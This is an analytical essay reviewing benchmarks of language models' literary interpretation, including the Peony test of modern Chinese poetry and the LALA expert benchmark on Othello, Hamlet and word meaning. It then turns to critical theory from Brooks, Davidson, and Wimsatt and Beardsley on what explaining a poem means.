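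Each of the 800 line-ordering questions gives part of a poem in the correct order and shuffles the rest. In "The Scar", the speaker compares a scar on one hand to a grandfather's neglected grave. The shuffled lines describe a memory cut into the hand when the speaker, as a child, worked with the grandfather. The scar has sunk into a warm little nest, and it often calls people who left long ago to return. "Return" is a line by itself that must come directly after the calling, and only one option puts it there. Grammar is therefore enough to answer the question, which Lan and colleagues present as a test of following the poem's emotional progression. The word for the people called back, *gùrén*, can mean either old friends or the dead, so the scar may be calling the grandfather, but a model could restore the lines without noticing this.

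For the image-filling task, Lan and colleagues removed 695 nouns from 400 poems. "Late Autumn" begins with the wind in the distance drawing blood from something, and the options are mulberry leaves, ginkgo, sunset clouds and the poet's own choice, red leaves. Later in the poem, autumn turns something to frost, and the answer is "moonlight". Comparing moonlight to frost is a very old convention in Chinese poetry, so a model that knows it can fill this blank without following the rest of the poem.

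The hardest task is to fill 2,424 blanks across all 800 poems by choosing the missing sentences or parts of sentences. "A Blade of Grass" describes grass growing on a grave. Autumn puts it out like a fire, and in the first missing line spring lights it again. Two more blanks are filled by "At Qingming, if / no one comes", after which the grass mourns for itself. Qingming is the spring festival when families tend graves, so the grass is doing what the dead person's family has failed to do. This is a good question because answering it requires knowing a custom the poem doesn't explain and connecting several lines.

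### How poets revised the questions

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models tested, suggested which images and sentences to remove and drafted the wrong options. Two professional poets who also research poetic theory then reviewed every question and replaced or substantially rewrote most of these options. They dropped questions about missing images that had more than one reasonable answer. They also rewrote wrong sentences that merely repeated the images of the right one, so that models couldn't succeed by matching words. In the ordering tasks, they replaced options with obvious breaks.

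This is more careful than leaving a model's distractors unchecked, but grammar still offers a shortcut to the answer in "The Scar". Sunset clouds would also fit the poem, since they are red and far away and the wind could let their blood. The two poets could easily have missed such alternatives if they knew which option was the original. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained no obvious advantage from helping to write the test, as its best score for images was only 0.05 points above that of Kimi-K2.5, another Chinese model.

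Lan and colleagues chose contemporary poems to reduce the risk that models had memorised them. All 800 come from AIGenPoetry, a collection made for research on detecting machine-written verse. Lan and colleagues date its release to November 2025, after the reported training cut-offs of all the models, but *Benchmarking the Detection of LLMs-Generated Modern Chinese Poetry* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already described it that September. Wang, Wu and colleagues obtained the poems directly from six poets who have published collections and won prizes, and they do not say that the poems were unpublished. Some may therefore have been in print or online for years.

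Lan and colleagues do not report asking the models to recite the poems, which would have been a useful check. Still, most of these poems have probably been explained by few critics, so recalled commentary should be a much smaller problem here than with Shakespeare's sonnets.

### Thinking before answering

Lan and colleagues ran four models both with and without thinking mode. In this table, the score without thinking comes first:

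| Model | Stanza order | Line order | Images | Sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.0% → 50.0% | 49.3% → 67.6% | 66.1% → 76.1% | 37.2% → 39.8% | 49.9% → 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.0% → 54.6% | 51.0% → 76.6% | 72.9% → 79.9% | 42.1% → 45.9% | 53.0% → 64.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.5% → 57.6% | 56.1% → 77.7% | 69.0% → 76.5% | 42.2% → 44.9% | 54.2% → 64.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.4% → 56.9% | 63.0% → 71.5% | 75.3% → 79.8% | 48.9% → 48.9% | 59.9% → 64.3% |
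| GPT-5.1 (without thinking only) | 39.1% | 43.3% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (with thinking only) | 68.4% | 85.3% | 78.9% | 63.5% | 74.0% |

After correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro averages 65% and GPT-5.1 averages 29%. Gemini's 85.3% for line order is much higher than its poor results at ordering new poems in classical forms, but this test only required it to pick one of four options, while the classical test required it to produce the whole order itself.

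Thinking raised the four models' scores by an average of 18 points for line order, 7 for images, 6 for stanza order and only 2 for sentences. The prompts asked for a brief analysis even when thinking was off, so the comparison is between a little reasoning and a lot. The gains may be uneven because a model can check a proposed line order for broken sentences, as in "The Scar", and more time allows more checking. More time would probably help less in choosing between two sentences that both fit. But Gemini scored 63.5% for sentences, so many of the original lines can be identified, and the other models' difficulty can't all be due to arbitrary answers.

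Thinking also has mixed effects on other kinds of interpretation. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with different amounts of thinking. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the similes of Fig-QA by 10.7 points, but it made most of the open models less likely to infer from "some boys play" that not all of them do. It made 30 of the 40 read "some", "or" or both more literally. Models often accepted the implied meaning early in their reasoning and rejected it later.

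A tendency to reason away implied meanings could hurt a model reading poetry, where so much is implied. But it probably doesn't explain the small gains on Peony's sentences. Both DeepSeek-V4 models gained only 3 or 4 points on them, yet Kou and colleagues found that these models read "some" less literally with thinking on.

The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 is hard to interpret because Gemini ran only with thinking and GPT-5.1 only without. Lan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.1's weakness to a reliance on surface meaning and trouble with Chinese cultural references. For example, it missed the link between Zhuangzi's dream and the autumn water. The lack of thinking may also have contributed. In *LitVISTA*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to label the role of each event in chapters of fiction and connect the events. With thinking on, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.08 to 0.36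 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.37 to 0.20. GPT-5.1 might therefore have done much better on Peony with thinking on, but results from a different task can't predict this.

### The perfect rate

Most of the poems with missing sentences have several blanks, so Lan and colleagues also report a "perfect rate", the share of poems in which a model filled every blank correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest perfect rate for sentences, at 30.77%, and GPT-5.1 had the lowest, at 8.88%. For images, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate, at 69.10%.

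Lan and colleagues argue that these lower figures show that models can handle individual images but fail to coordinate several in one poem. But a perfect rate will always be lower than the ordinary score if a model makes any mistakes in poems with more than one blank. The poems have about three missing sentences each. If Gemini had a 63.5% chance of getting each one right, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would complete a three-blank poem about 26% of the time (0.635 × 0.635 × 0.635), which is slightly below its actual rate.

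The same is true of every other model's perfect rate for sentences. GPT-5.1, for instance, would be expected to complete about 5% of three-blank poems. The comparison is rough because some poems have fewer blanks and some are easier, which would raise the perfect rate. But it gives no sign of special difficulty with coordination.

The perfect rate is still useful to anyone who needs a whole poem restored correctly, and it can fall even when average accuracy rises. With thinking on, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose more of the missing sentences correctly, but its perfect rate fell from 11.62% to 9.38%.

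Lan and colleagues could test coordination directly by giving a model the correct answer to one blank and checking whether it did better on the others. A model that used the connections between lines should benefit, especially in a poem like "A Blade of Grass", where the mention of Qingming makes "no one comes" much easier to choose.

### A poem about copying calligraphy

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking on, made the study's most informative mistakes on a poem called "Copying Calligraphy". Students of Chinese calligraphy learn by copying old masters stroke by stroke. In the poem, written characters travel through history, and the speaker looks for the bones of true script.

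The first missing line ends with Chinese characters leaping onto something, and in the next line they pass through a rain of arrows. The options for what they leap onto are an ox cart, a camel's hump, the bow of a boat and a horse's back. The poet chose the horse, which suits a battle best. DeepSeek chose the ox cart. That option also mentions bamboo slips, an early writing material, and the Orchid Pavilion, where Wang Xizhi wrote the most famous work of Chinese calligraphy in 353. These details fit the poem's subject, but DeepSeek's choice doesn't account for the arrows in the next line.

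Lan and colleagues also fault DeepSeek for choosing the Orchid Pavilion instead of Shanyin in Kuaiji, the place named in the correct option. This criticism is weaker, because the Orchid Pavilion was in Shanyin. Wang's preface names both, so only the horse distinguishes the two answers.

DeepSeek's second mistake is more serious. In the poem, the ancients have disappeared into the mountains of time, and the missing line describes what they did there. In the next line, a dot, a slanting stroke and a hook appear, with "footprints fitting footprints". In the poet's missing line, the ancients leave footprints in the snowfield of *xuan* paper, which is used for calligraphy. The white page is snow, the brushstrokes are footprints, and a student copying a master is stepping in the master's tracks. In DeepSeek's version, the ancients hide the glint of fish scales in the deep pool of an inkstone. Inkstones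 belong in a poem about calligraphy, but this line leaves the footprints unexplained and loses the poem's best metaphor.

A model could fill in both blanks correctly and still miss an allusion in the lines printed in full, because neither question tests for it. Those lines mention a long snake in a mountain valley and, on an eastern slope, a toad under an ugly stone. "Mountain Valley" and "Eastern Slope" were the literary names of Huang Tingjian and Su Shi, two great calligraphers of the eleventh century. In a well-known anecdote, Su jokes that Huang's thin strokes look like snakes hanging from a tree, and Huang replies that Su's squat characters look like toads squashed under stones.

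### Poets and other readers take the test

Lan and colleagues asked five professional poets and four other readers to answer questions on 40 randomly chosen poems. The poets had published collections and had written for more than eight years, and none had written poems in Peony. The other readers had studied Chinese at undergraduate level but had no formal training in modern poetry. This table gives each group's average and, in brackets, its lowest and highest individual scores:

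| Task | Professional poets | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Stanza order | 40.0% (10–80) | 37.5% (30–50) |
| Line order | 56.0% (40–80) | 40.0% (30–60) |
| Images | 71.8% (47–94) | 61.8% (47–71) |
| Sentences | 38.0% (17–70) | 25.8% (20–30) |
| Average | 51.4% (41–71) | 41.3% (35–50) |

In thinking mode, all five models averaged higher than the poets, both overall and on each of the four tasks. Without thinking, three of the five still had a higher overall average. The other readers scored below every model, and on missing sentences they did no better than guessing.

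In their main discussion, Lan and colleagues mention that the poets outperformed the other readers, but they don't compare either group with the models. That comparison undermines their conclusion that the models are substantially limited. The models make many mistakes, but a score of 64% is still above the professional poets' average of 51%.

The results also don't show that these models understand poetry better than poets do. Judging by the human scores, each person seems to have answered questions on only ten poems per task, while the models' scores cover the whole test. The ten poems may have been unusually hard, and Lan and colleagues don't report the models' scores on the same sample. The poets' scores also varied widely. One poet averaged 71%, better than every model except Gemini 3 Pro, and without that poet the group's average would be 46.5%. One of the other readers scored 50%,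 higher than three of the poets. With only five poets, the average for poets like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 66%, a range that includes the scores of every model in thinking mode except Gemini, even before allowing for the small number of poems.

Good readers can also perform unevenly across these tasks. The best poet got 94% of the images and 70% of the sentences right, but only four of the ten line orders. The poet who did best on line order, with eight out of ten, restored only one of the ten stanza orders. As a published poet, they probably understood the other nine poems too.

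### The poet's line and other possible lines

The answer key is based on the poet's original wording, but the poet may have had several good lines to choose from. If the rest of the poem makes one line much better than the others, finding it requires interpretation. The footprints in the calligraphy poem are a clear example. If several lines work, a correct answer may come from knowing what this kind of poet usually writes. Language models should be good at that, since it is a form of predicting text.

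Wang, Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect such cases when they note that modern Chinese poetry doesn't need to be coherent or fluent and that its poets often break the rules of grammar on purpose. They use this to explain why incoherence is a poor sign of machine writing, but it also applies to Peony. If a poem can change direction without warning, its stanzas may have several convincing orders, and a wrong sentence can't be ruled out just because it interrupts the mood.

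A similar problem arises even with fixed expressions. Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, tested 13 models on 100 Italian proverbs. When the true ending was among the options, GPT-4o chose it 92% of the time. When the researchers removed it, making "none of the other answers" correct, GPT-4o's score fell to 64% and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 75% to 6%. For nearly all the models, the most common mistake was choosing a literal synonym of the missing ending. Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorised patterns than on a deeper understanding of the proverbs.

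The models were told to complete each proverb exactly, so a synonym was wrong. But a model that picks "at higher volume compared to speech" to follow "Actions speak" has some grasp of the ending's meaning. The mistake is easy to identify because a proverb has one accepted form, whereas in a new poem the only standard is the author's choice, and a synonym might have made an equally good line.

Lan and colleagues could ask several poets who had not seen the originals to answer each question and give reasons. This would show which questions have answers that readers can work out. If most of the poets agreed on the original line, a model's choice of another line would count against it. If they disagreed, their reasons would be more useful than their choices. In "Late Autumn", for example, a reader who chooses the sunset clouds because they are red and far away has understood the image of blood,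 while one who chooses ginkgo, whose leaves turn yellow, probably hasn't.

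## Expert questions on Shakespeare and literary style

The LALA benchmark, which Foster and colleagues released in October 2026, requires explanations, whereas a multiple-choice test like Peony records only which line a reader chose. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote LALA's 236 open questions, with an ideal answer to each. Seventeen models answered the questions, and six of the experts who had written ideal answers graded the responses.

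Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest (72.3%), followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (64.4%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59.9%). As a group, the three models did worse on texts than on logic. Some of the hardest questions altered a famous passage or made a false claim about one, and models often gave the standard interpretation anyway.

### Scores on logic, language and texts

The markers gave 2 for a satisfactory answer that covered the required points, 1 for a substantial answer that was incomplete or partly wrong, and 0 for little or no successful analysis. A model's percentage is its average mark divided by two. A score of 50% could therefore mean that half the answers got 2 and half got 0, or that every answer got 1.

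Only 41 of the questions involve literary analysis. The main comparison includes 40 of these, on which the 17 models averaged 35.1%. That average is a poor guide to how well the best models did, because two of the 17 are base models that scored almost nothing on the whole test and several others are small. Leaving out the two base models would raise the average to almost 40%.

Foster and colleagues do not give a literary score for the leading models alone. The closest figure comes from the keywords attached to each question, which name the concepts or skills it tests. The markers' scores for these show how often each group of models earned full credit:

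| Models | Logic | Linguistics | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 73.3% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Twelve open post-trained models | 47.1% | 34.1% | 27.4% |

Besides literature, the "texts" column includes 49 questions on philology (the historical study of language and texts), 23 of which also concern the sounds of speech. But across all 17 models, scores for literary analysis were only slightly lower than for texts as a whole (35.1% against 36.9%), so the leading models probably earned full credit on about half of the literary keywords.

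That result is hard to judge because nobody gave the questions to people. An expert who had not written the ideal answers would probably lose marks too, just as the PhD students who took *KRISTEVA* often disagreed with one another.

### A tender word in *Othello*

One question asks the model to explain how Othello's speech about his wife Desdemona demonstrates his jealous suspicions. The quoted speech begins "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee", and Othello adds that when he stops loving her, "Chaos is come again".

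Othello is not yet suspicious of Desdemona when he calls her a "wretch". The ideal answer cites Samuel Johnson, an eighteenth-century editor of Shakespeare, for the view that the word here is a term of the "softest and fondest tenderness". A modern reader could also misread "But I do love thee", which means "if I do not love thee". Othello is calling damnation on himself if he doesn't love her, but someone who took "but" in its usual modern sense might think he loves her against his better judgement.

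The 17 models earned 10 of the 34 marks available, or 29%. When Sol marked answers to reworded versions of the question, the average was 8.5%. These scores don't show whether the models could interpret the old sense of "wretch", because the question also tests whether they reject its premise. A model might interpret the word correctly and still follow the instruction to argue for jealousy, since post-training rewards following instructions. Another might use the plot to reject the premise without interpreting "wretch" at all.

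The premise is also easy to accept because *Othello* is famous as a play about jealousy. A critic could salvage part of it by pointing out that an audience that knows the story will hear foreshadowing in "when I love thee not", but the critic would still have to make clear that Othello himself suspects nothing.

In another question, models must show how the meaning of "honest" in *Othello* resolves into unambiguous praise of the hero. This premise looks false too, since the characters mostly apply the word to Iago, who is deceiving them. The models again averaged 29%. A lack of commentary can't explain the low score, because Empson wrote a well-known essay on the word's use in the play.

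Researchers could separate the effects of the false premise and the old word by asking the "wretch" question in four versions. Two would keep the claim about jealousy, and two would just ask what Othello feels. In each pair, one version would use "wretch" and the other "darling". The false premise would be the cause if a model went wrong only when the question mentioned jealousy, and the old word would be the cause if it went wrong only with "wretch".

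### What models know about old words

"Wretch" can express contempt or affection for the same person, and models may find such differences in attitude hard to detect. Timofeev (2026), in *Using large language models to verify semantic shift parameters*, asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 whether a word's meaning differed between two quotations from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The test used 100 pairs of quotations for the words "earl", "queen", "clown" and "churl", and the meaning had changed in 75 of them. GPT-5.2 judged 70 pairs correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 60 correctly.

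Answering "different" every time would have got 75 right. GPT-5.2 found 50 of the 75 changes but also reported a change in five of the unchanged pairs. Claude found 35 and never reported one wrongly. Timofeev considers GPT-5.2 better overall. But averaging accuracy on changed and unchanged pairs gives both models 73%, so the main difference may be that Claude needed a larger change before it called two meanings different.

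Both models found only five of the 15 changes in attitude, and both missed the change in "clown" from a countryman to an ignorant person. GPT-5.2 did find all 15 cases in which a meaning had narrowed, as when "earl" went from any warrior to a particular rank of nobleman. Timofeev concludes that models cannot reliably detect a change in attitude unless the surrounding words make it explicit.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 pairs, since a model that found five of them could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The instructions may also have lowered the models' scores. The models had to answer 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", without explaining, so they could not say that the word referred to the same sort of person but with more scorn, which some lexicographers might call one meaning.

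Models seem to do better when they can describe a meaning in their own words. Ciletti (2026), in *Inspicio*, cites an earlier study in which models gave word meanings more accurately when they wrote definitions freely than when they chose from a fixed list. The free definitions were up to 98% accurate under the most permissive marking. Ciletti then asked recent open models to translate Latin and Ancient Greek sentences and define a verb in each. Software searched a large English dictionary database for senses matching these definitions.

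The test set had 150 verbs of perception, such as the Latin *video*, which can mean "see" or "understand". The best combination of model and software listed the correct sense in its first 50 suggestions 96% of the time. Fifty is a long list, so this shows only that the definitions were rarely far off. But it suggests that a model might define "wretch" correctly when asked about the word and still overlook its tender sense when asked about jealousy.

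Older tests were much less demanding. *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?* (Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, 2024) compared three small models' guesses for a word removed from each of 60 sentences. In "Why wilt ___ be offended by that?", BERT gave "thou" a probability of 71%, while MacBERTh, a similar model trained on texts from 1500 to 1950, gave it 99%. In a sentence that suited either Shakespeare's English or modern English, BERT preferred "here" and MacBERTh preferred "hither".

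The researchers rated each guess from −1 (Early Modern English) to 1 (modern English), averaged the ratings weighted by probability, and measured how close this average came to the sentence's own rating. In a later version of the study, Cuscito and colleagues suggest that MacBERTh did best on the old sentences because its training included Early Modern texts from the start. The test is now mainly of historical interest. A model that supplies "thou" has learned which pronoun goes with "wilt", but it may still fail to interpret the sentence correctly.

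Modernizing spelling is another separate skill. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) includes 7,489 words of English from 1500 to 1650, in which models must change spellings such as "fallynge" to "falling" but keep obsolete words and forms such as "hath". Even perfect modernization would not clarify misleading words such as "wretch".

Levchenko's *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* compares old passages with modern versions of them, which none of these tests does. For 732 sentences from five seventeenth-century Italian books, the originals were on average 2.4 times as hard for a small Qwen model to predict as the modern versions. For Alessandro Manzoni's *I Promessi Sposi*, a very famous nineteenth-century novel, the figure was 1.7. Both figures may be too high, because language models wrote the modern versions, and text by one model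 tends to be easy for another to predict.

Telling the model when a text was written made the old texts about 60% less surprising, which considerably reduced their extra difficulty. Levchenko also used software to compare the overall meaning of the old and modern sentences. Average similarity was at least 0.85, where 1 means identical, which Levchenko takes as confirmation that models can represent historical meaning. That may hold for finding documents on a topic, but two sentences can score as very similar even if a word expresses affection in one and contempt in the other.

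### Hamlet's soliloquy as a chatbot's reply

Another LALA question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style and format of an AI chatbot, and the model must analyse the effect of the new style. All 17 answers scored zero. Foster and colleagues found that none adequately explained how the rewriting changed the speech's meaning and made it a parody. Sol marked 170 answers to reworded versions of the question, giving 168 of them no credit and two partial credit.

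A good answer would have to consider both the original speech and the altered one. In a chatbot's style, "To be, or not to be" might become a tidy list of pros and cons with an offer of further help. The joke would be the contrast between that cheerful efficiency and a man who can't decide whether to go on living. Sol, also one of the models tested, took the altered speech as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. That is a reasonable precaution with a person in distress, but Sol didn't answer the literary question.

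Every model scored zero on 11 of the 236 questions, possibly because of faults in the questions or the marking. On two of the 11, Sol's marks for the reworded versions averaged 36% and 47%, so a strict marker or an unclear question seems more likely than a complete failure by the models. But Sol marked the Hamlet question almost as severely as the human marker did, so the models probably did fail it.

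The original speech surely appears many times in these models' training data. An altered text is usually a way to check whether a model is repeating an old explanation, but this question is about the alteration itself. Foster and colleagues describe a recurring error in which models give a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording. Another question presents an argument that moves from a statement about the past to a conclusion about the future. Thirteen of the 17 models got half marks, and models often recognised the logical pattern but did not explain the change of tense.

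The models also settled too quickly on one meaning in a question that didn't involve a famous text. One person says there is a lot of backstory, and another replies, "Drop the lore man." To "drop" the lore could mean to share it or to leave it out. DeepSeek R1 interpreted the reply as an impatient request to leave it out, while Gemini interpreted it as a friendly request to hear everything. Gemini mentioned the other meaning but dismissed it. The ideal answer keeps both meanings, as Empson did with the ruined choirs.

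Sol's separate marks for each criterion fit this pattern. On literary analysis, the models averaged 83.7% for relevance but only 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for covering the points in the ideal answer. They usually wrote about the right subject but made mistakes or left out important points. A demanding ideal answer may partly explain the low mark for coverage, but it is less likely to explain the low mark for accuracy.

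This is plausibly because a model's training data contains many accounts of Othello's jealousy and very few of a speech in which he isn't jealous, which makes the usual account the most likely output. These are trick questions, and the average score on the 20 that test misleading premises or altered wording was only 25.4%. But students also ask questions with false premises, usually because they have misremembered the plot. A model that answers the "wretch" question as asked would confirm the student's mistake and supply evidence for it.

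### Whether post-training adds skills one at a time

The largest differences in LALA are between base models and post-trained models from the same family. These are the scores from human markers:

| Family | Base | Post-trained | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.5% | 34.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek | 2.7% (V3 Base) | 40.5% (V3) | 49.1% (R1) |

Foster and colleagues infer that post-training makes knowledge of language usable, which is reasonable if "usable" means that the model can answer an expert's question. They also argue that post-training adds skills piecemeal, without producing a general ability to interpret language, but this claim needs much better evidence.

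The comparison put the base models at a disadvantage, because they are not trained to answer questions. The researchers gave them no worked examples to show what kind of text to produce, and limited them to shorter answers. A score of 2.5% therefore doesn't show that a base model has no sense of irony or ambiguity. Foster and colleagues cite a study in which base models showed some grasp of what speakers imply, and another in which instruction training made models worse at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

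The group results look more like a general improvement than a set of skills added separately. The three leading models earned full credit more often than the open post-trained ones by 26 percentage points in logic, 27 in linguistics and 25 in texts. If post-training added separate skills, we would expect different companies' models to have different strengths. The main evidence for separate skills is that scores are uneven, highest in logic and lowest in texts, but the questions on texts may be harder or their ideal answers may require more.

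These are averages, so an individual model could still be unusually good with style and poor with ambiguity. Scores for each model in each category would show whether such models exist. Even then, a researcher would need to know what each company had trained its model to do before concluding that skills didn't spread beyond that training.

Foster and colleagues also cite the lack of a significant link between a model's size and its number of partial-credit answers (those scored one). That number is a poor measure of ability, because a better model can raise some answers from zero to one and others from one to two, leaving the number of ones unchanged. Still, size is clearly not the only factor, since Gemma 4 31B scored 51.1%, slightly more than DeepSeek R1, which is more than 20 times as large.

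### Agreement on models and disagreement on answers

The human markers and Sol gave 13 of the 17 models the same rank, and no model's rank differed by more than two places. They agreed on which model was better in 132 of the 136 pairs. This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on who did the marking, although the wide spread of scores, from 2.5% to 72.3%, makes agreement easier. However, Sol ranked itself second and Gemini third, while the human markers ranked Gemini second and Sol third.

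Agreement was much weaker on single questions. Foster and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between each model's two scores on the same question, and about one pair in five differed by at least one mark out of two. On "Drop the lore man", the human markers gave the models an average of 12%, while Sol gave them 44%. Sol may have given half marks for explaining only one of the two meanings, while the human marker usually gave none. On one literary question, the human marker gave an average of 88% and Sol gave 2%.

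Some of these differences come from the rewording of the questions. Qwen3 14B wrote nearly all the new versions, some of which changed the task. One original question asked for a "Miltonic sonnet", which is a specific form, but a reworded version asked for a sonnet inspired by Milton. Another question used a passage by Kant with the word "genome" inserted, to test whether models would notice the anachronism. One rewording added a question about Kant's philosophy, which drew attention away from the inserted word.

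Qwen3 14B was the less reliable judge. It gave full marks to GPT-OSS 120B's wrong explanation of the joke about a "number", and it ranked that model second, while the other two rankings both placed it eleventh.

Only one person marked each original answer, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would have agreed. The markers could also see which model had written each answer, and the records that Sol received contained the model's name. Someone who expects Claude Fable 5 to do well may read an ambiguous sentence in its favour. Hiding the names would be easy. Having a second person mark the answers to the 41 literary questions alone would add about 700 marks.

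Most questions also have a single ideal answer. This causes little trouble for the "wretch" question, because anyone who thinks Othello is already jealous has misread the scene. It matters more for questions about style, where a critic might notice something the question writer had not. About 50 of the ideal answers are only examples of a good response, and the markers had to rely on their own judgement for those.

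The leading companies have released several models since, but nobody seems to have published LALA scores for them. All the questions and ideal answers are public, so anyone could run the test, but developers could also train on it, deliberately or not. A model trained on the ideal answer to the "wretch" question, which includes Johnson's note, would get the question right without checking the premise. A fair test of newer models therefore needs fresh questions of the same kind.

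## Whether an accurate explanation of a poem is a reading of it

A model that answered every question in the LALA benchmark correctly, including the one about Othello's "wretch", could explain old words, ambiguities and altered passages as well as the experts who wrote the ideal answers. Its score would not show whether it could argue for a disputable reading of a whole poem. Long before language models existed, critics and philosophers disagreed about the difference between explaining a poem and reading it, and their arguments affect what the test scores mean.

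### What a paraphrase leaves out

In a 1947 book chapter, *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, the American critic Cleanth Brooks distinguished a poem's structure from the statement readers extract from it. He compared the structure to a ballet, a piece of music, and a play, which reaches its conclusion through conflict. He held that a true poem is an experience rather than a statement about one.

Shakespeare's Sonnet 73 could be summarized by saying that the speaker is old and that the young man loves him more because he knows this. The poem compares old age to a season, then to a single evening, then to a dying fire, so the time left keeps shrinking. The last two lines present the coming loss as a reason for stronger love. Someone who reads only the summary learns the conclusion but doesn't feel the time running out.

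This is a good argument against replacing poems with summaries, but Brooks did not mean it as an argument against explaining them. According to IAI's *The ineffability of meaning*, he accepted that paraphrasing a poem was possible up to a point and could be useful. The argument also applies to human critics. Empson's paragraph on the ruined choirs isn't the poem either, but that doesn't make it worse as criticism.

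Brooks's account suggests that a good explanation should include how the poem moves and what it has to overcome. Few of the tests require this. *KRISTEVA*, for example, left out the step in which students build an argument. IAI also points out that a complete paraphrase would need metaphors of its own, which would then need paraphrasing. GPT-4's explanation of "Love is radiance" had this problem.

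### Davidson's case against metaphorical meaning

Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, agrees that nobody can paraphrase a metaphor, but for a more radical reason. He argues that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean, so "there is nothing there to paraphrase". On this view, Shakespeare's line means only that the boughs are ruined choirs, which is false. The metaphor works by making readers notice likenesses between the boughs and choirs.

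Davidson reaches this position by rejecting the alternatives. He argues that words in a metaphor don't take on an extended meaning, because if "face" in "the face of the waters" simply applied to water as well as to people, waters would really have faces and the metaphor would disappear. Nor does a metaphor have a hidden meaning alongside the literal one, because that meaning should survive when the metaphor dies and becomes an ordinary phrase. "He was burned up" once made people picture smoke coming out of his ears, but now it means only that he was very angry. A metaphor can't just mean the same as the matching simile either, because everything is like everything else in some way, so the metaphor would be trivial.

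Davidson's main opponent was the philosopher Max Black, who held that a metaphor has a content of its own and that a literal paraphrase loses some of the metaphor's insight. Black explained Schopenhauer's remark that a geometrical proof is a mousetrap by saying that both offer a false reward, entice their victims gradually and lead to an unpleasant surprise. Davidson replied that the remark doesn't specify any of these likenesses, and that the list could go on forever. He asked why, if the metaphor had a definite content, a clever enough writer couldn't state it.

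Camp's *Davidson on Metaphor* finds some puzzling inconsistencies in Davidson's essay but concludes that its overall position is indeed this radical. An obvious objection is that people can get metaphors wrong. For example, someone who hears that a woman's commitment is as sturdy as plywood and concludes that she is committed has misunderstood. Davidson can accept this because he allows that a metaphor has a point, which further words can bring out. An answer can miss that point even if the metaphor has no hidden meaning.

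A test of metaphor interpretation can therefore still be valid if Davidson is right, but its scores measure something different. On Black's view, GPT-4's marks on the Serbian metaphors would show how much of their content it recovered, whereas on Davidson's they would show how often it named a likeness that the judges found apt, and no answer could be complete. Davidson's view is a reason to prefer marking schemes like the Serbian one, which accepted any apt comparison, to a key that lists the acceptable answers.

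Davidson also compares metaphors to jokes, which can make people notice something without stating it. A person can explain a joke correctly without finding it funny. In the same way, a model's correct explanation of a metaphor doesn't show that the metaphor had any effect on it.

One of Davidson's examples, taken from Empson, matters particularly for old poems. In some lines by John Donne, the blood labours to produce "spirits". Modern readers almost always take the word as a metaphor, but Donne meant it literally. The physiology of his time held that spirits were a thin, active part of the blood. Empson found it curious that learning this left the poetry unaffected. Davidson thinks there must be some change, or most of what is interesting about metaphor would be lost.

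Readers can see metaphors in archaic language that the poet meant literally. If a test's designers made this mistake about Donne's "spirits" and asked what the metaphor means, a model could get full marks for an elegant answer that repeats their mistake.

### Intention and the poem on the beach

Davidson was writing about what words mean, but many critics have been more interested in what authors mean. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. They considered whether the mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" allude to a line by Donne. A critic could have written to Eliot and asked, but Wimsatt and Beardsley thought his reply would have had nothing to do with the poem, and compared asking him to settling a bet.

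Wang and colleagues had Chinese poets mark GPT-4's explanations of the poets' own poems. Wimsatt and Beardsley would have objected that these marks measure GPT-4's agreement with the poets rather than its understanding of the poems.

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued in "Against Theory" (1982) that a text's meaning is what its author intended, so critics can't choose between meaning and intention. In their thought experiment, which Timothy Bewes describes in *What if?*, retreating waves leave a poem by Wordsworth on the sand. Knapp and Michaels thought that anyone who found it would have to either assume that somebody had written it or conclude that the marks only looked like words.

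This gives testers little guidance, although it sounds like support for asking the poet. Michaels still maintains that every critic who reads anything is dealing with the author's intention. If so, Empson and Paulin were both doing that when they reached different conclusions about the ruined choirs. In *Reply to Suther and Bewes*, Michaels also accepts that he has no ambition to change how anyone practises criticism.

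Language models have made the poem on the beach seem less far-fetched. In June 2023, *Critical Inquiry*'s online forum *Again Theory* returned to the dispute about meaning and intent "in the time of stochastic parrots". The term "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper that criticised large language models partly because people use language to convey intentions and the models have none.

In his contribution, *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), Ted Underwood points out that this criticism differs from Knapp and Michaels's position. The 2021 paper treats meaning as separate from intent and needing to be grounded in it, while Knapp and Michaels deny that the two can be separated. Underwood thinks the success of language models supports another theory, that meaning is collective. He finds it ironic that humanists trained on Michel Foucault, who held a similar view, now side with the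 paper against that view.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's output can be true or false even though no chain of human communication connects its names to the things they name. Bunz (2026) argues in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* that the way models calculate meaning is fundamentally different from human language, even when the results look similar.

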